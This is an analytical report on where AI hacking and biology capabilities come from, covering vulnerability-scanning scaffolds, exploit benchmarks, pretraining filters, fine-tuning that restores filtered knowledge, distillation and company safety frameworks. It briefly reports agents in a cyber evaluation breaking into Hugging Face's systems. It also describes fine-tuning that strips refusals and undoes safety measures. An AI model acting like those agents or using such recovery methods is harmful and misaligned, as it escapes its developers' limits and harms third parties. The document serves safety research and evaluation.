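The scanner eliminated GPT-OSS-20B's false alarms about this flaw without changing the weights, but it also led to one missed detection. The comparison doesn't isolate the scanner's effect because the models were also given a whole file to read instead of one function. The last column counts only false alarms about the known flaw, not other mistaken reports on the same file.

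Fort then ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using one of OpenAI's smallest models. Hundreds of findings remained after the automatic review. Fort examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with the help of coding assistants and reported several real bugs, including a memory error apparently about 26 years old. The scanning and testing cost less than $100 in total. Cheap models can therefore discover unknown flaws in a large codebase, at least when a better model or a person checks the most promising reports. Fort does not claim that the scanner found the subtle OpenBSD flaw, and expects it to miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE's full system has found.

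An independent blog post, *System Over Model, Tested*, reran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files. On the first try, Gemma 4 31B missed the known flaw, and GPT-OSS-20B noticed it but dropped it during review. Gemma then found the flaw in all 17 further scans, and GPT-OSS-20B kept it in 11 of 14 further reviews. False alarms were the more persistent problem. Of the 30 findings that survived Gemma's first run, one was a real defect, and it wasn't the known flaw.

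The blogger then added a stage in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw. This cut the 30 findings to five, and the stage kept the known flaw in five separate checks. GPT-OSS-20B's list fell from 21 to four. This is better evidence for AISLE's argument than the original tests, because only the scaffold changed. However, the blogger had read all 30 findings before adding the stage, so the stage might work less well on unfamiliar code. A person also still had to check the remaining findings.

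### Tests that name only the file

Other testers told models which file to examine but not what was wrong with it. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), the security company Semgrep simply asked five models to find vulnerabilities. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) tested models on six flaws whose discovery Anthropic had attributed to Mythos Preview or that they could link to it with high confidence. The blog post *Will It Mythos?* (2026) used nine flaws, mostly with one attempt per model. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes a more structured workflow that reviews code in chunks.

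| Test | Flaws | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | OpenBSD | No complete explanation in 40 attempts |
| Semgrep | FreeBSD | No complete explanation in 40 attempts; GPT-5.4 came close twice |
| David and Gervais | Six, including both of these | GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of 18 attempts, an older Claude in 1 and Kimi K2 in none |
| *Will It Mythos?* | Nine | The leading models that finished the test found four |
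| Vidoc Security | OpenBSD | Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none of 3 |
| Vidoc Security | FreeBSD | Both models succeeded in 3 of 3 runs |

Most of these results contradict the idea that any competent model will find the flaws once it has the right file. But Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's attempts and found it in all three of Vidoc Security's. Such a large difference with the same model suggests that the workflow mattered a lot, although the two companies may have graded answers differently and the chunks may have narrowed the search considerably.

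A few failed attempts also don't show that a model can't find a flaw. Anthropic made a thousand runs on OpenBSD, and a model that rarely succeeds might have found the flaw in that many runs. Someone would then have had to pick the correct report out of all the wrong ones.

David and Gervais's test probably understates what the models can do. Each stage was limited to 20 turns and 15 minutes, and the models could read the code but, unlike Mythos Preview, could not run the affected software. The paper labels one model "Claude Opus 4.7", but the identifier it lists belongs to a Claude Opus 4 release from May 2025, so that model's result is not evidence about Opus 4.7.

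More importantly, none of these tests included Mythos Preview. They show that public models often fail when given a file and a short search, but not how often Mythos Preview would have succeeded under the same conditions. David and Gervais similarly conclude that the public evidence does not yet separate the model's effect from the effects of elicitation and the search budget.

A later comparison by Semgrep, *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, did include Mythos. It ranks Mythos 15th of 17 for the share of known flaws found in one category, in which a web application lets users reach data that isn't theirs. The ranking is weak evidence about the model itself, because Mythos ran inside a product designed to look for many kinds of flaw and Semgrep graded its answers with a different method. Semgrep also sells a scanner that did well in the comparison.

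### Writing exploits

The evidence that the capability comes from the model is much stronger for exploit writing. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitBench, which gives models 41 past flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the patches that fixed them. Because the patches show where each flaw is, the models don't have to find the flaws themselves. All models used the same harness with 300 turns, and programs scored the exploits.

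Mythos Preview gained full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so in the standard harness, and the only other model on the leaderboard to succeed did so on two of the 41, using a proprietary scaffold. On this task, changing the model had a much larger effect than using that scaffold. Anthropic ran the Claude tests itself, but the benchmark's academic developers verified the results and the records of the runs.

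ExploitGym, a second academic benchmark, covers 898 past flaws in a wider range of software and sets a two-hour limit. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15. Both ran in Claude Code, so this gap also comes mostly from the models.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The index is good evidence of a jump in exploit writing, but it can't show which part of the training caused it.

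AISLE does not really dispute this. In Fort's tests, models only had to reason about exploits, and none proposed the method that Mythos Preview had used to overcome a practical obstacle in the FreeBSD attack. Fort suggested that this kind of creative step set Mythos Preview apart, and later wrote that AISLE did not claim to match it at writing exploits. In much of the original argument, the two sides were discussing different stages of an attack. Anthropic's strongest evidence was about exploits, while AISLE's was about recognising flaws.

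The distinction also matters for defence. A defender can repair a flaw without writing an exploit for it, so AISLE's kind of system may provide much of what defenders need. An attacker needs a working exploit, and in spring 2026 the model was the scarce component for producing one. Exploits also help defenders, because they prove that a reported flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview produced fewer false alarms.

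### More discoveries or more spending

Companies found more flaws after Mythos Preview appeared. Epoch AI's count of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. May's total was about 3.6 times the baseline, so if the organisations also spent three times as much looking for flaws, the number found per dollar would have risen by only about 20%.

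Epoch AI therefore concluded that the improvement in discovery on a fixed budget was unclear. No benchmark for finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to separate the best models. Epoch AI thought the model's advantage in discovery probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

Results differ widely between projects. The penetration tester's review reports that Firefox fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 and attributes 271 of them to Mythos. In the file-transfer tool curl, Mythos reported five supposedly confirmed flaws, but the maintainers accepted only one, which was minor. Several other AI tools had already examined curl, so there may have been few easy flaws left to find. Some flaws evidently remained, because Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that curl later had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication.

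Fort also compares how many published vulnerabilities each company was credited with finding. In one FreeBSD release cycle, AISLE and Anthropic had three each. In an OpenSSL release in April, AISLE had five and Anthropic had one, which AISLE had also reported. Outside maintainers confirmed these discoveries, but the counts do not show how much time, money or effort each company spent searching each project.

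They also don't isolate the scaffold's effect. Fort describes AISLE's system as running on widely available models, "fine-tuned and scaffolded with care by security professionals". Some of its success may therefore come from fine-tuning and some from human expertise. To support the claim that the system matters more than the model, AISLE would need to report results for different models in the same system, including one without its fine-tuning.

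### Two checkpoints of one model

Some of the confusion came from the name "Mythos Preview", which covered at least two sets of weights. *How good is Mythos?* concluded that the model was tied with GPT-5.5 on AISI's evaluations. Epoch AI explains that those tests used an early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5, and that the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

The two results on The Last Ones mentioned earlier came from different checkpoints. The earlier one completed three runs in ten, and the newer one completed six. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the newer checkpoint also completed a second AISI range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Shah's article presents the model as having gained abilities in the month after its launch, but according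 to Epoch AI, partners had received the stronger version on launch day.

The difference between six successes and three could easily be due to chance. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result and the newer checkpoint's lead in Epoch AI's index make a real improvement more likely.

The early checkpoint could already work as an agent, so it had almost certainly finished pretraining. If the improvement between the two versions is real, it would then have come from later training, which gives some support to the view that fine-tuning contributed to the model's hacking skill. But Anthropic has not published how it trained the model between the checkpoints, and training on general coding could explain the gain just as well as training on hacking.

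### Experiments that could settle the rest

Settling the open question about discovery requires testing every model in every scaffold. Evaluators could run Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B in both Anthropic's scaffold and AISLE's, with the same dollar budget for each combination. Each system would search whole projects for flaws whose details were published only after the models were trained, and would also examine repaired versions of the same code. The score would be the number of real flaws found per dollar, including the cost of people checking false alarms. AISLE's claim that a good system can replace a stronger model for this task would be right if GPT-OSS-120B came close to Mythos Preview in AISLE's scaffold, and wrong if Mythos Preview stayed far ahead in both scaffolds.

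Only Anthropic could run the experiment that would decide between general improvement and RL on hacking. It would fine-tune two copies of the Mythos base model with equal compute, one on the original mixture of tasks and the other on the same mixture with ordinary programming tasks in place of the security tasks. Both would then attempt ExploitBench in the standard harness. If the second copy still exploited nearly as many flaws as the first, Anthropic's explanation would be right. If its score fell to almost nothing, training on security tasks would have been essential. Anthropic could answer part of the question without new training by publishing whether its RL tasks included hacking and how each saved checkpoint scored.

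## What can be kept out of pretraining, and what fine-tuning can put back

Developers can test what pretraining contributes by training two models that differ only in whether they see text on a dangerous subject, then comparing their scores. They then fine-tune the model that didn't see the text on the missing subject and measure how much of the difference disappears. The second test matters as much for safety as the first, because anyone who has the weights can do this fine-tuning.

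Let u be the unfiltered model's score and f(B) the filtered model's score after fine-tuning with a budget B. The share of the lost ability that fine-tuning restores is:

recovery(B) = [f(B) − f(0)] / [u − f(0)]

If recovery is close to 1 on a small budget, leaving the material out of pretraining gave little protection. If it is close to 0, that budget was too small, but a larger one might still work. The budget has to include fine-tuning data as well as computation, because an attacker may find the data harder to get than the computation.

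### Training with and without the dangerous text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the unfiltered data and removed documents related to biological threats from the data for the others.

The filter checked every document against a list of technical terms and flagged about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The strong version removed everything it flagged. A weaker version did the same in pretraining, but in mid-training it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept nearly half of them as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the training computation. The filtered models were trained twice on some of the remaining text to keep the number of training tokens the same for all models.

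To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so a model can do well without knowing much. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

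The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on biothreat-related text. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times what models protected by existing methods could withstand. The full fine-tuning run took about 17 hours on two specialised chips.

If the flagged documents were of average length, the filter removed about 42 billion tokens of pretraining text, well over 100 times as much as this attack put back. Much of the removed text was probably harmless biology, so the shortfall in relevant material was smaller, but the experiment can't show what would happen if an attacker had all the relevant material.

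O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 fine-tuning steps a large number either, since someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands more. They expect good data to be the main obstacle. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble. Their models were small, had no instruction training and answered only multiple-choice questions, so the result may not hold for an advanced agent.

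### Missing knowledge and suppressed knowledge

Developers more often try to suppress dangerous knowledge after a model has learned it. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with one such method, circuit breaking, which disrupts the internal processing behind an ability.

| Test | Filtered pretraining data | Circuit breaking on the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Better than no protection | Better than filtering |
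| Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text | Ability stayed low | Ability returned quickly |
| Fine-tuning on biothreat-related text | Substantial resistance | Much less resistance |
| Prompt contains a passage with the answer | Model could use it | Model mostly failed to use it |
| Fine-tuning, and the answer in the prompt | No protection | No protection |

The encyclopedia result is the most useful one for attribution. That text contained almost nothing about biological threats, so the knowledge the circuit-broken model showed after training on it must already have been in the weights. The filtered model did not recover under the same training, which is good evidence that it lacked the knowledge. Evaluators could use this test on other models when they can't tell whether fine-tuning is revealing an ability or adding it.

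A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. A scaffold with web search could supply such passages automatically. They reply that if the information is that easy to find, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is fair for a single fact but weaker for a task that requires finding and combining many facts, because a capable agent could do that work for someone who lacks the training. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model improved its resistance to several attacks, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning together with a passage in the prompt.

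O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the protection by training models on false statements about biological threats, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. The false documents were supposed to contain no correct answers, so the researchers suspect that familiarity with biological language helped the models guess. Some of the "recovery" in any experiment of this kind could have the same cause.

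Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on knowledge. When other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining, their models were not consistently harder to turn towards harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests doesn't require any particular fact. If so, a filter can remove the documents that supply the facts, but there is no comparable set of documents to remove for the behaviour.

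### Putting viruses back into Evo 2

Evo 2 learns from DNA much as a language model learns from text. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report that they excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and others) from the model's training data. The model predicted the sequences of these viruses poorly, and its ratings of mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements.

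In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning could undo the exclusion. They trained the seven-billion-weight version on viral sequences. In some tests, they held back one species or genus (a group of related species) to see whether the model could generalise to it.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predicting sequences of a held-back species, after training on others in its genus | Within 50 steps, as good as on harmless sequences from pretraining |
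| Predicting sequences of a held-back genus, first family | Error measure about 20% lower after 1,000 steps, but still worse than on harmless sequences |
| Predicting sequences of a held-back genus, second family | No significant improvement after 2,000 steps |
| Ranking the effects of mutations in human viruses | Correlation with laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 2,000 steps |

The 50 steps took less than an hour on one specialised chip. Quick recovery within a genus is unsurprising because its species are usually very similar, but it means an attacker would not need data on every species. Recovery across genera was much harder, so the protection from filtering depends on how closely the available data resemble what was removed.

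A correlation of 0.164 is about what ESM 2, a protein model trained without such a filter, achieves on the same test, so recovery is nearly complete by that comparison. The comparison is imperfect because ESM 2 is a different kind of model with different training, but there is no unfiltered copy of Evo 2 to use instead. The ability is weak in absolute terms, since a correlation of 0.164 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the rankings. Wei and colleagues say the model's abilities cannot readily be exploited for harm.

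Wei and colleagues also found signs of the excluded knowledge before any fine-tuning. Using laboratory results for a few thousand mutations, they fitted a simple formula that predicts a mutation's effect from the model's internal activity. For other mutations, its predictions correlated with the laboratory results at 0.159, almost as high as after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning. They conclude that the base model had already learned something relevant from the genomes it was trained on.

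However, the same procedure worked to some extent on Llama-3.1-8B, a text model with no special training on DNA. Evo 2's correlation was 52.8% higher, which means Llama's was about 0.10. So roughly two thirds of Evo 2's correlation can be obtained without its pretraining, perhaps because the formula can be fitted to simple patterns in the laboratory results. The remaining third is better evidence of what Evo 2 inferred from other organisms.

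The data that Evo 2's developers excluded is still widely available, because public databases hold millions of viral sequences. Some actors may have more data than that, and *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders can't easily assess what a model could gain from private or state-controlled datasets.

### Why gpt-oss gained more in biology than in hacking

The worst-case study of gpt-oss, described earlier, also shows what fine-tuning can add to a model that has already been trained extensively. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material from the pretraining data and roughly halved the share of several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then tried to make the model as dangerous as they could without redoing its pretraining.

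For biology, they used RL to reward compliance with harmful requests, skilful web browsing and correct answers to specialist questions. For cybersecurity, they used RL on 264 hacking challenges and gave the model a terminal and a web browser. They compared the biology results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3. In cybersecurity, they compared the model only with the ordinary o3, which almost never refused those tasks.

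The fine-tuned model was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, though on most tests at least one rival came close to the original gpt-oss. In tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The rival open models were not fine-tuned in this way, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach the "High" level in either field.

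The model improved more at biology than at hacking, mainly because fine-tuning removed refusals and improved browsing, neither of which helped much with hacking. The model ignored the browser in 74% of hacking attempts, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Its main remaining weakness in hacking was managing long tasks, where its earlier agent training had probably already provided the easy gains.

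The researchers also gave the model extra practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where it was furthest behind human experts. It still didn't reach their level. Fine-tuning with a browser worked well for making written knowledge available, but a few extra practice sets did not replace laboratory experience.

Wallace and colleagues found little sign that halving the biology data had made a difference. The model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and no such reduction. The two models differ in other ways, so this is much weaker evidence than a comparison of two otherwise identical models. But there is a simple reason to expect a small effect. If a developer drops each document with a probability of one half, a fact that appears in m documents disappears completely with probability:

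(1/2)^m

If a developer deletes half the training documents at random, a fact that appears in one document has a 50% chance of disappearing, while a fact that appears in ten has about a 0.1% chance. If the developer instead shows the model every document half as often, no facts disappear. *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly everything its filter could recognise, which is very different from either of these interventions.

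The cyber result is now more outdated than the explanation for it. In 2025, gpt-oss could not complete even OpenAI's easy cyber ranges without hints, but the open-weight Kimi K3 has since completed The Last Ones. The origin of Kimi K3's abilities is disputed, because US agencies say its developer trained it partly on the outputs of an American model.

### When another model supplies the training data

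In distillation, a developer fine-tunes a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026).

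This complicates attribution because part of the ability's history lies outside the system. The teacher's training produced the answers, the researchers chose which ones to keep, and the student's pretraining let it learn from them. But the finished student no longer depends on the teacher, so the fine-tuned Qwen model would have worked exactly as before if OpenAI had switched off o1. The scarce resource was access to o1 while the researchers collected the examples.

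A student's published training cost can be misleading for the same reason. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million to train its V3 model. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI object that this figure leaves out the true cost of data from American models. A student's training compute can likewise be small because someone else paid for the teacher's.

The three US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, and call distillation the "core" of those companies' development. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

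Billions of tokens from six companies' campaigns are few compared with the 330 billion used in K2-Horizon's final fine-tuning alone. But a small amount of well-chosen data can have a large effect, as the half-kilobyte program for Olmo3 showed. The agencies have good evidence of widespread copying if their account of the requests is right, but neither a record of requests nor a token count can show how much the copied data improved the models.

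The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, months before either model, so they can't explain the original R1's performance and could have contributed only to later versions.

"Main reason" is also an ambiguous claim about credit. If good engineering and a strong base model are needed to benefit from a teacher's answers, removing either the engineering or the answers could erase most of the progress, so both sides could point to a large effect. A useful test would be to fine-tune two copies of one base model with equal compute, one on a teacher's outputs and the other on the developer's own data. American companies could try this with public Chinese base models, although some of those may already have been trained on outputs from American models during mid-training.

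Distillation doesn't always work. When Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful hacking attempts by a forerunner of o3, its scores did not improve. The demonstrations may have been too few, or gpt-oss may already have learned most of the skills they showed. AsiaOne reports that distillation can transfer selected skills to a cheaper model but can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

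A student model may also fail to pick up abilities that its teacher has. O'Brien and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers distilled small models on filtered data and found the unwanted abilities hard to restore. So distillation can itself act as a filter, as long as the teacher's outputs leave out the dangerous material.

### Rare knowledge and general skill

For abilities that depend on rare knowledge, filtering pretraining data is worth doing, especially before a developer publishes the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering took few resources, had no visible effect on general ability, and withstood training that quickly undid other protections. It should work best when few documents contain the knowledge and outsiders can't easily collect replacements. It works less well when the missing data are public, as with Evo 2, or when the model can look up the answer with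 a browser. Distillation should also be a smaller threat for these abilities, because a teacher model that refuses dangerous questions gives the student no answers to copy.

Filtering is much less promising for abilities that depend on general skill, such as finding flaws in software. This is partly an inference, because none of these experiments removed cybersecurity material from pretraining. Ordinary code in the training data already teaches a model to read code, predict what it will do and notice mistakes. A developer that removed enough material to prevent this would probably end up with a model that programs poorly. Leaving out descriptions of particular attacks might still slow a model down, though it could work out some of them or look them up.

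General skill also passes more easily through distillation. The US agencies list software engineering and agentic tasks among the abilities that Chinese companies copied. A request for help with a programming task looks much the same whether it comes from a customer or from someone building a rival model. If Anthropic is right that Claude Mythos became good at hacking through general improvements in coding and reasoning, a student model could acquire part of that skill from answers that no safety filter would block.

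Many biological tasks need both rare knowledge and general skill. Filtering that knowledge out of the pretraining data can make a model fail at such a task even if it reasons well. But more capable agents are better at finding scattered information and working out what is missing, so the same filter will probably give less protection as models improve, except where the missing knowledge is secret or comes only from laboratory work.

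## Which component company safety frameworks test

Much of the testing described so far was research. When a company decides whether to release a model, it relies on tests that follow its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities it looks for and what protections it adds when it finds them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published a framework. Three of the most important are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

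What a company tests, and when it retests, should depend on where it expects gains in dangerous capabilities to come from. Retesting only after a large training run makes sense if those gains come mainly from pretraining, but it would miss gains from a better scaffold for an old model.

| Framework | What the company assesses | How hard testers have to try | What leads to a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
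| Anthropic, version 3.4 | All public models and the riskiest internal ones | "Significant effort", with no set scaffold, fine-tuning or token budget | Three to six months passing, or a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Models it plans to deploy, and major agent systems | Best available scaffolds, highest settings and almost no refusals, with no set token budget | Any new or changed deployment that might reach a threshold its existing protections don't cover |
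| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Frontier models | About as hard as a motivated attacker, according to the company's 2025 safety paper | A first external release, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities (the rule in version 3.0) |

### Anthropic's old triggers and their replacement

Until February 2026, Anthropic had one trigger for gains from pretraining and another for gains from everything added later. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, a model needed a full assessment if it met either of two conditions:

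- its effective compute, measured on tests in the dangerous fields, was at least four times that of the last model to have a full assessment;
- six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

Effective compute works much like the compute-equivalent gain, so a fourfold rise means an improvement equivalent to using four times the original training compute. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining. For fine-tuning, prompts and scaffolds, it used elapsed time instead because it had no good way to measure their combined effect.

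If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the first trigger takes this long to fire:

months = 12 × log 4 / log g

Anthropic's current policy uses ninefold growth a year as an example. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months, so the six-month limit would come first. If progress doubled in speed, to 81-fold growth a year, the compute trigger would come first, after 3.8 months.

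The calendar trigger did not depend on the size of an improvement. If someone published a much better scaffold a week after an assessment, the next assessment might be almost six months away. Many of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. An increase that large from pretraining would have set off the first trigger. The employee in charge of the policy could order an earlier assessment but didn't have to.

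Anthropic originally tested its models every three months. Anthropic (2026) explains in its history of the policy that one round finished three days late because staff were still improving their elicitation. Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. The company thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models, but it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The change was reasonable because frequent tests add little if they all have the same weakness in elicitation.

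The same 2024 revision removed the fixed figures for how much compute Anthropic planned to spend on elicitation (1%) and how large a buffer it planned to keep below each threshold (sixfold). Anthropic concluded that specific methods go out of date and that nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence.

Version 3 dropped the compute and elicitation triggers. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its public models. The report also covers internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones through automated research or serious misalignment (pursuing goals their developers didn't intend). Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. It does the same within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly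 greater risks of these two kinds, though Version 3 sets no numerical threshold for "significantly" in any of these cases.

Anthropic must therefore review every public model at least twice a year, even if the model hasn't changed. It could use these reviews to test old models with new scaffolds, but the policy doesn't require this. Version 2.2 had a less firm timetable but stricter and more specific rules for elicitation. Testers had to use models without safety training, consider what a realistic attacker could add, and at least fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less.

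Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for rewriting its policy. The first is that the old thresholds were too ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but stronger models are available before such studies finish. The other two reasons are a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the policy's strictest requirements on its own. Anthropic also argues in the new policy that the world may end up less safe if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue.

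The argument about competition is harder to accept as a reason for weaker commitments, because every developer could use it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. The new policy commits it to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead in highly capable models.

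### A threshold with its own attribution problem

Anthropic's current policy limits running costs in one place. Anthropic will consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. A system that needed an enormous amount of test-time search to do all this work would not count until its cost fell within that limit.

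The threshold can also be met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Anthropic then faces the attribution problem at the scale of a whole company, because it has to separate the contribution of its models from those of extra staff and computing power.

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that its threshold compares the rate of progress with the past rate, not the rate there would have been without AI. If AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress slowed enough to leave the overall rate unchanged, the threshold would not be met. Anthropic chose this comparison because it wants to detect the start of rapid acceleration. But under this rule, its research could come to depend heavily on AI without crossing the threshold.

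### OpenAI's broader triggers

OpenAI's framework covers any new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks the company's existing protections don't address. Examples include new frontier models, agents that substantially advance what AI can do, and small updates or distilled models that turn out to be much stronger than expected. They also include major changes to how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* confirms that this coverage doesn't depend on a legal compute threshold.

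OpenAI's rules cover nearly every component, and they cover elicitation in more detail than Anthropic's current policy does. Testers try to elicit as much capability as the attacker they have in mind could, using the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss.

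OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound and promises to reassess its evaluations "as needed" when elicitation methods improve, but it sets no interval. If an outsider builds a much better scaffold for an old model, a new assessment depends on OpenAI noticing the scaffold and deciding that the improvement matters.

A footnote also makes an exception for fine-tuned, distilled or compressed versions of a model below the "High" level, which normally need no additional protections unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This saves a lot of work when fine-tuning only changes a model's tone. It is riskier when fine-tuning teaches a narrow technical skill, because ordinary tests may not show the gain that would give OpenAI a reason to look further.

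The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says version 2 explains more clearly than the previous version how tests and protections fit together. But it says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally doesn't state how confident OpenAI must be that its protections work. The triggers have a similar weakness, since an internal OpenAI group decides whether they cover an unclear case.

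Google DeepMind's rules also depend on judgement. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning tests followed by a broader assessment, in which the company identifies risks, analyses the model's capabilities and decides explicitly whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026, it added "tracked" capability levels in some fields. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes these levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability. A word like "meaningful" lets the company decide whether an improvement from a new scaffold is large enough to count.

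### Tests before training ends

A developer that tests a model only at release may already have been running a dangerous system internally for months. OpenAI's framework therefore allows the company to assess a checkpoint during development, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, almost four weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gave the first warning that the model might be Critical.

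That summer, OpenAI also paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and delayed certain larger RL runs for future versions of Astra even longer. It restarted a large run on August 28 under stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.

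This would put a trigger in the middle of fine-tuning, but it doesn't mean OpenAI attributes Astra's hacking skill to RL. RL can need special precautions even if the dangerous ability came from pretraining, because a model in RL takes actions, sometimes with powerful tools, and can do harm before training is finished. OpenAI paused its training after agents running a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

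### What the system cards disclose

A system card is a developer's account of a model's tests and risks, published when the model is released. OpenAI's recent system cards and launch documents show how its framework works in practice, and the largest gap concerns test-time search.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model run with parallel test-time compute. OpenAI ran the card's evaluations on the ordinary setting by default and generally treated those safety results as strong proxies for Pro. It had been more careful with GPT-5, which was close to the High threshold in biology. OpenAI tested the Pro version of that model separately on biology and noted that parallel compute could raise some scores. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI published a card for the Thinking version that didn't cover Pro.

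The framework calls for the "highest-capability tier of system settings", so testing only the ordinary setting appears to conflict with it. OpenAI could reasonably reply that a Pro test adds nothing when the model already has the strongest relevant protections, or is far below the threshold. But the ordinary setting will be a much better proxy for Pro on some tasks than on others. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, for example, making separate attempts helped far more with clinical conversations than with advanced mathematics.

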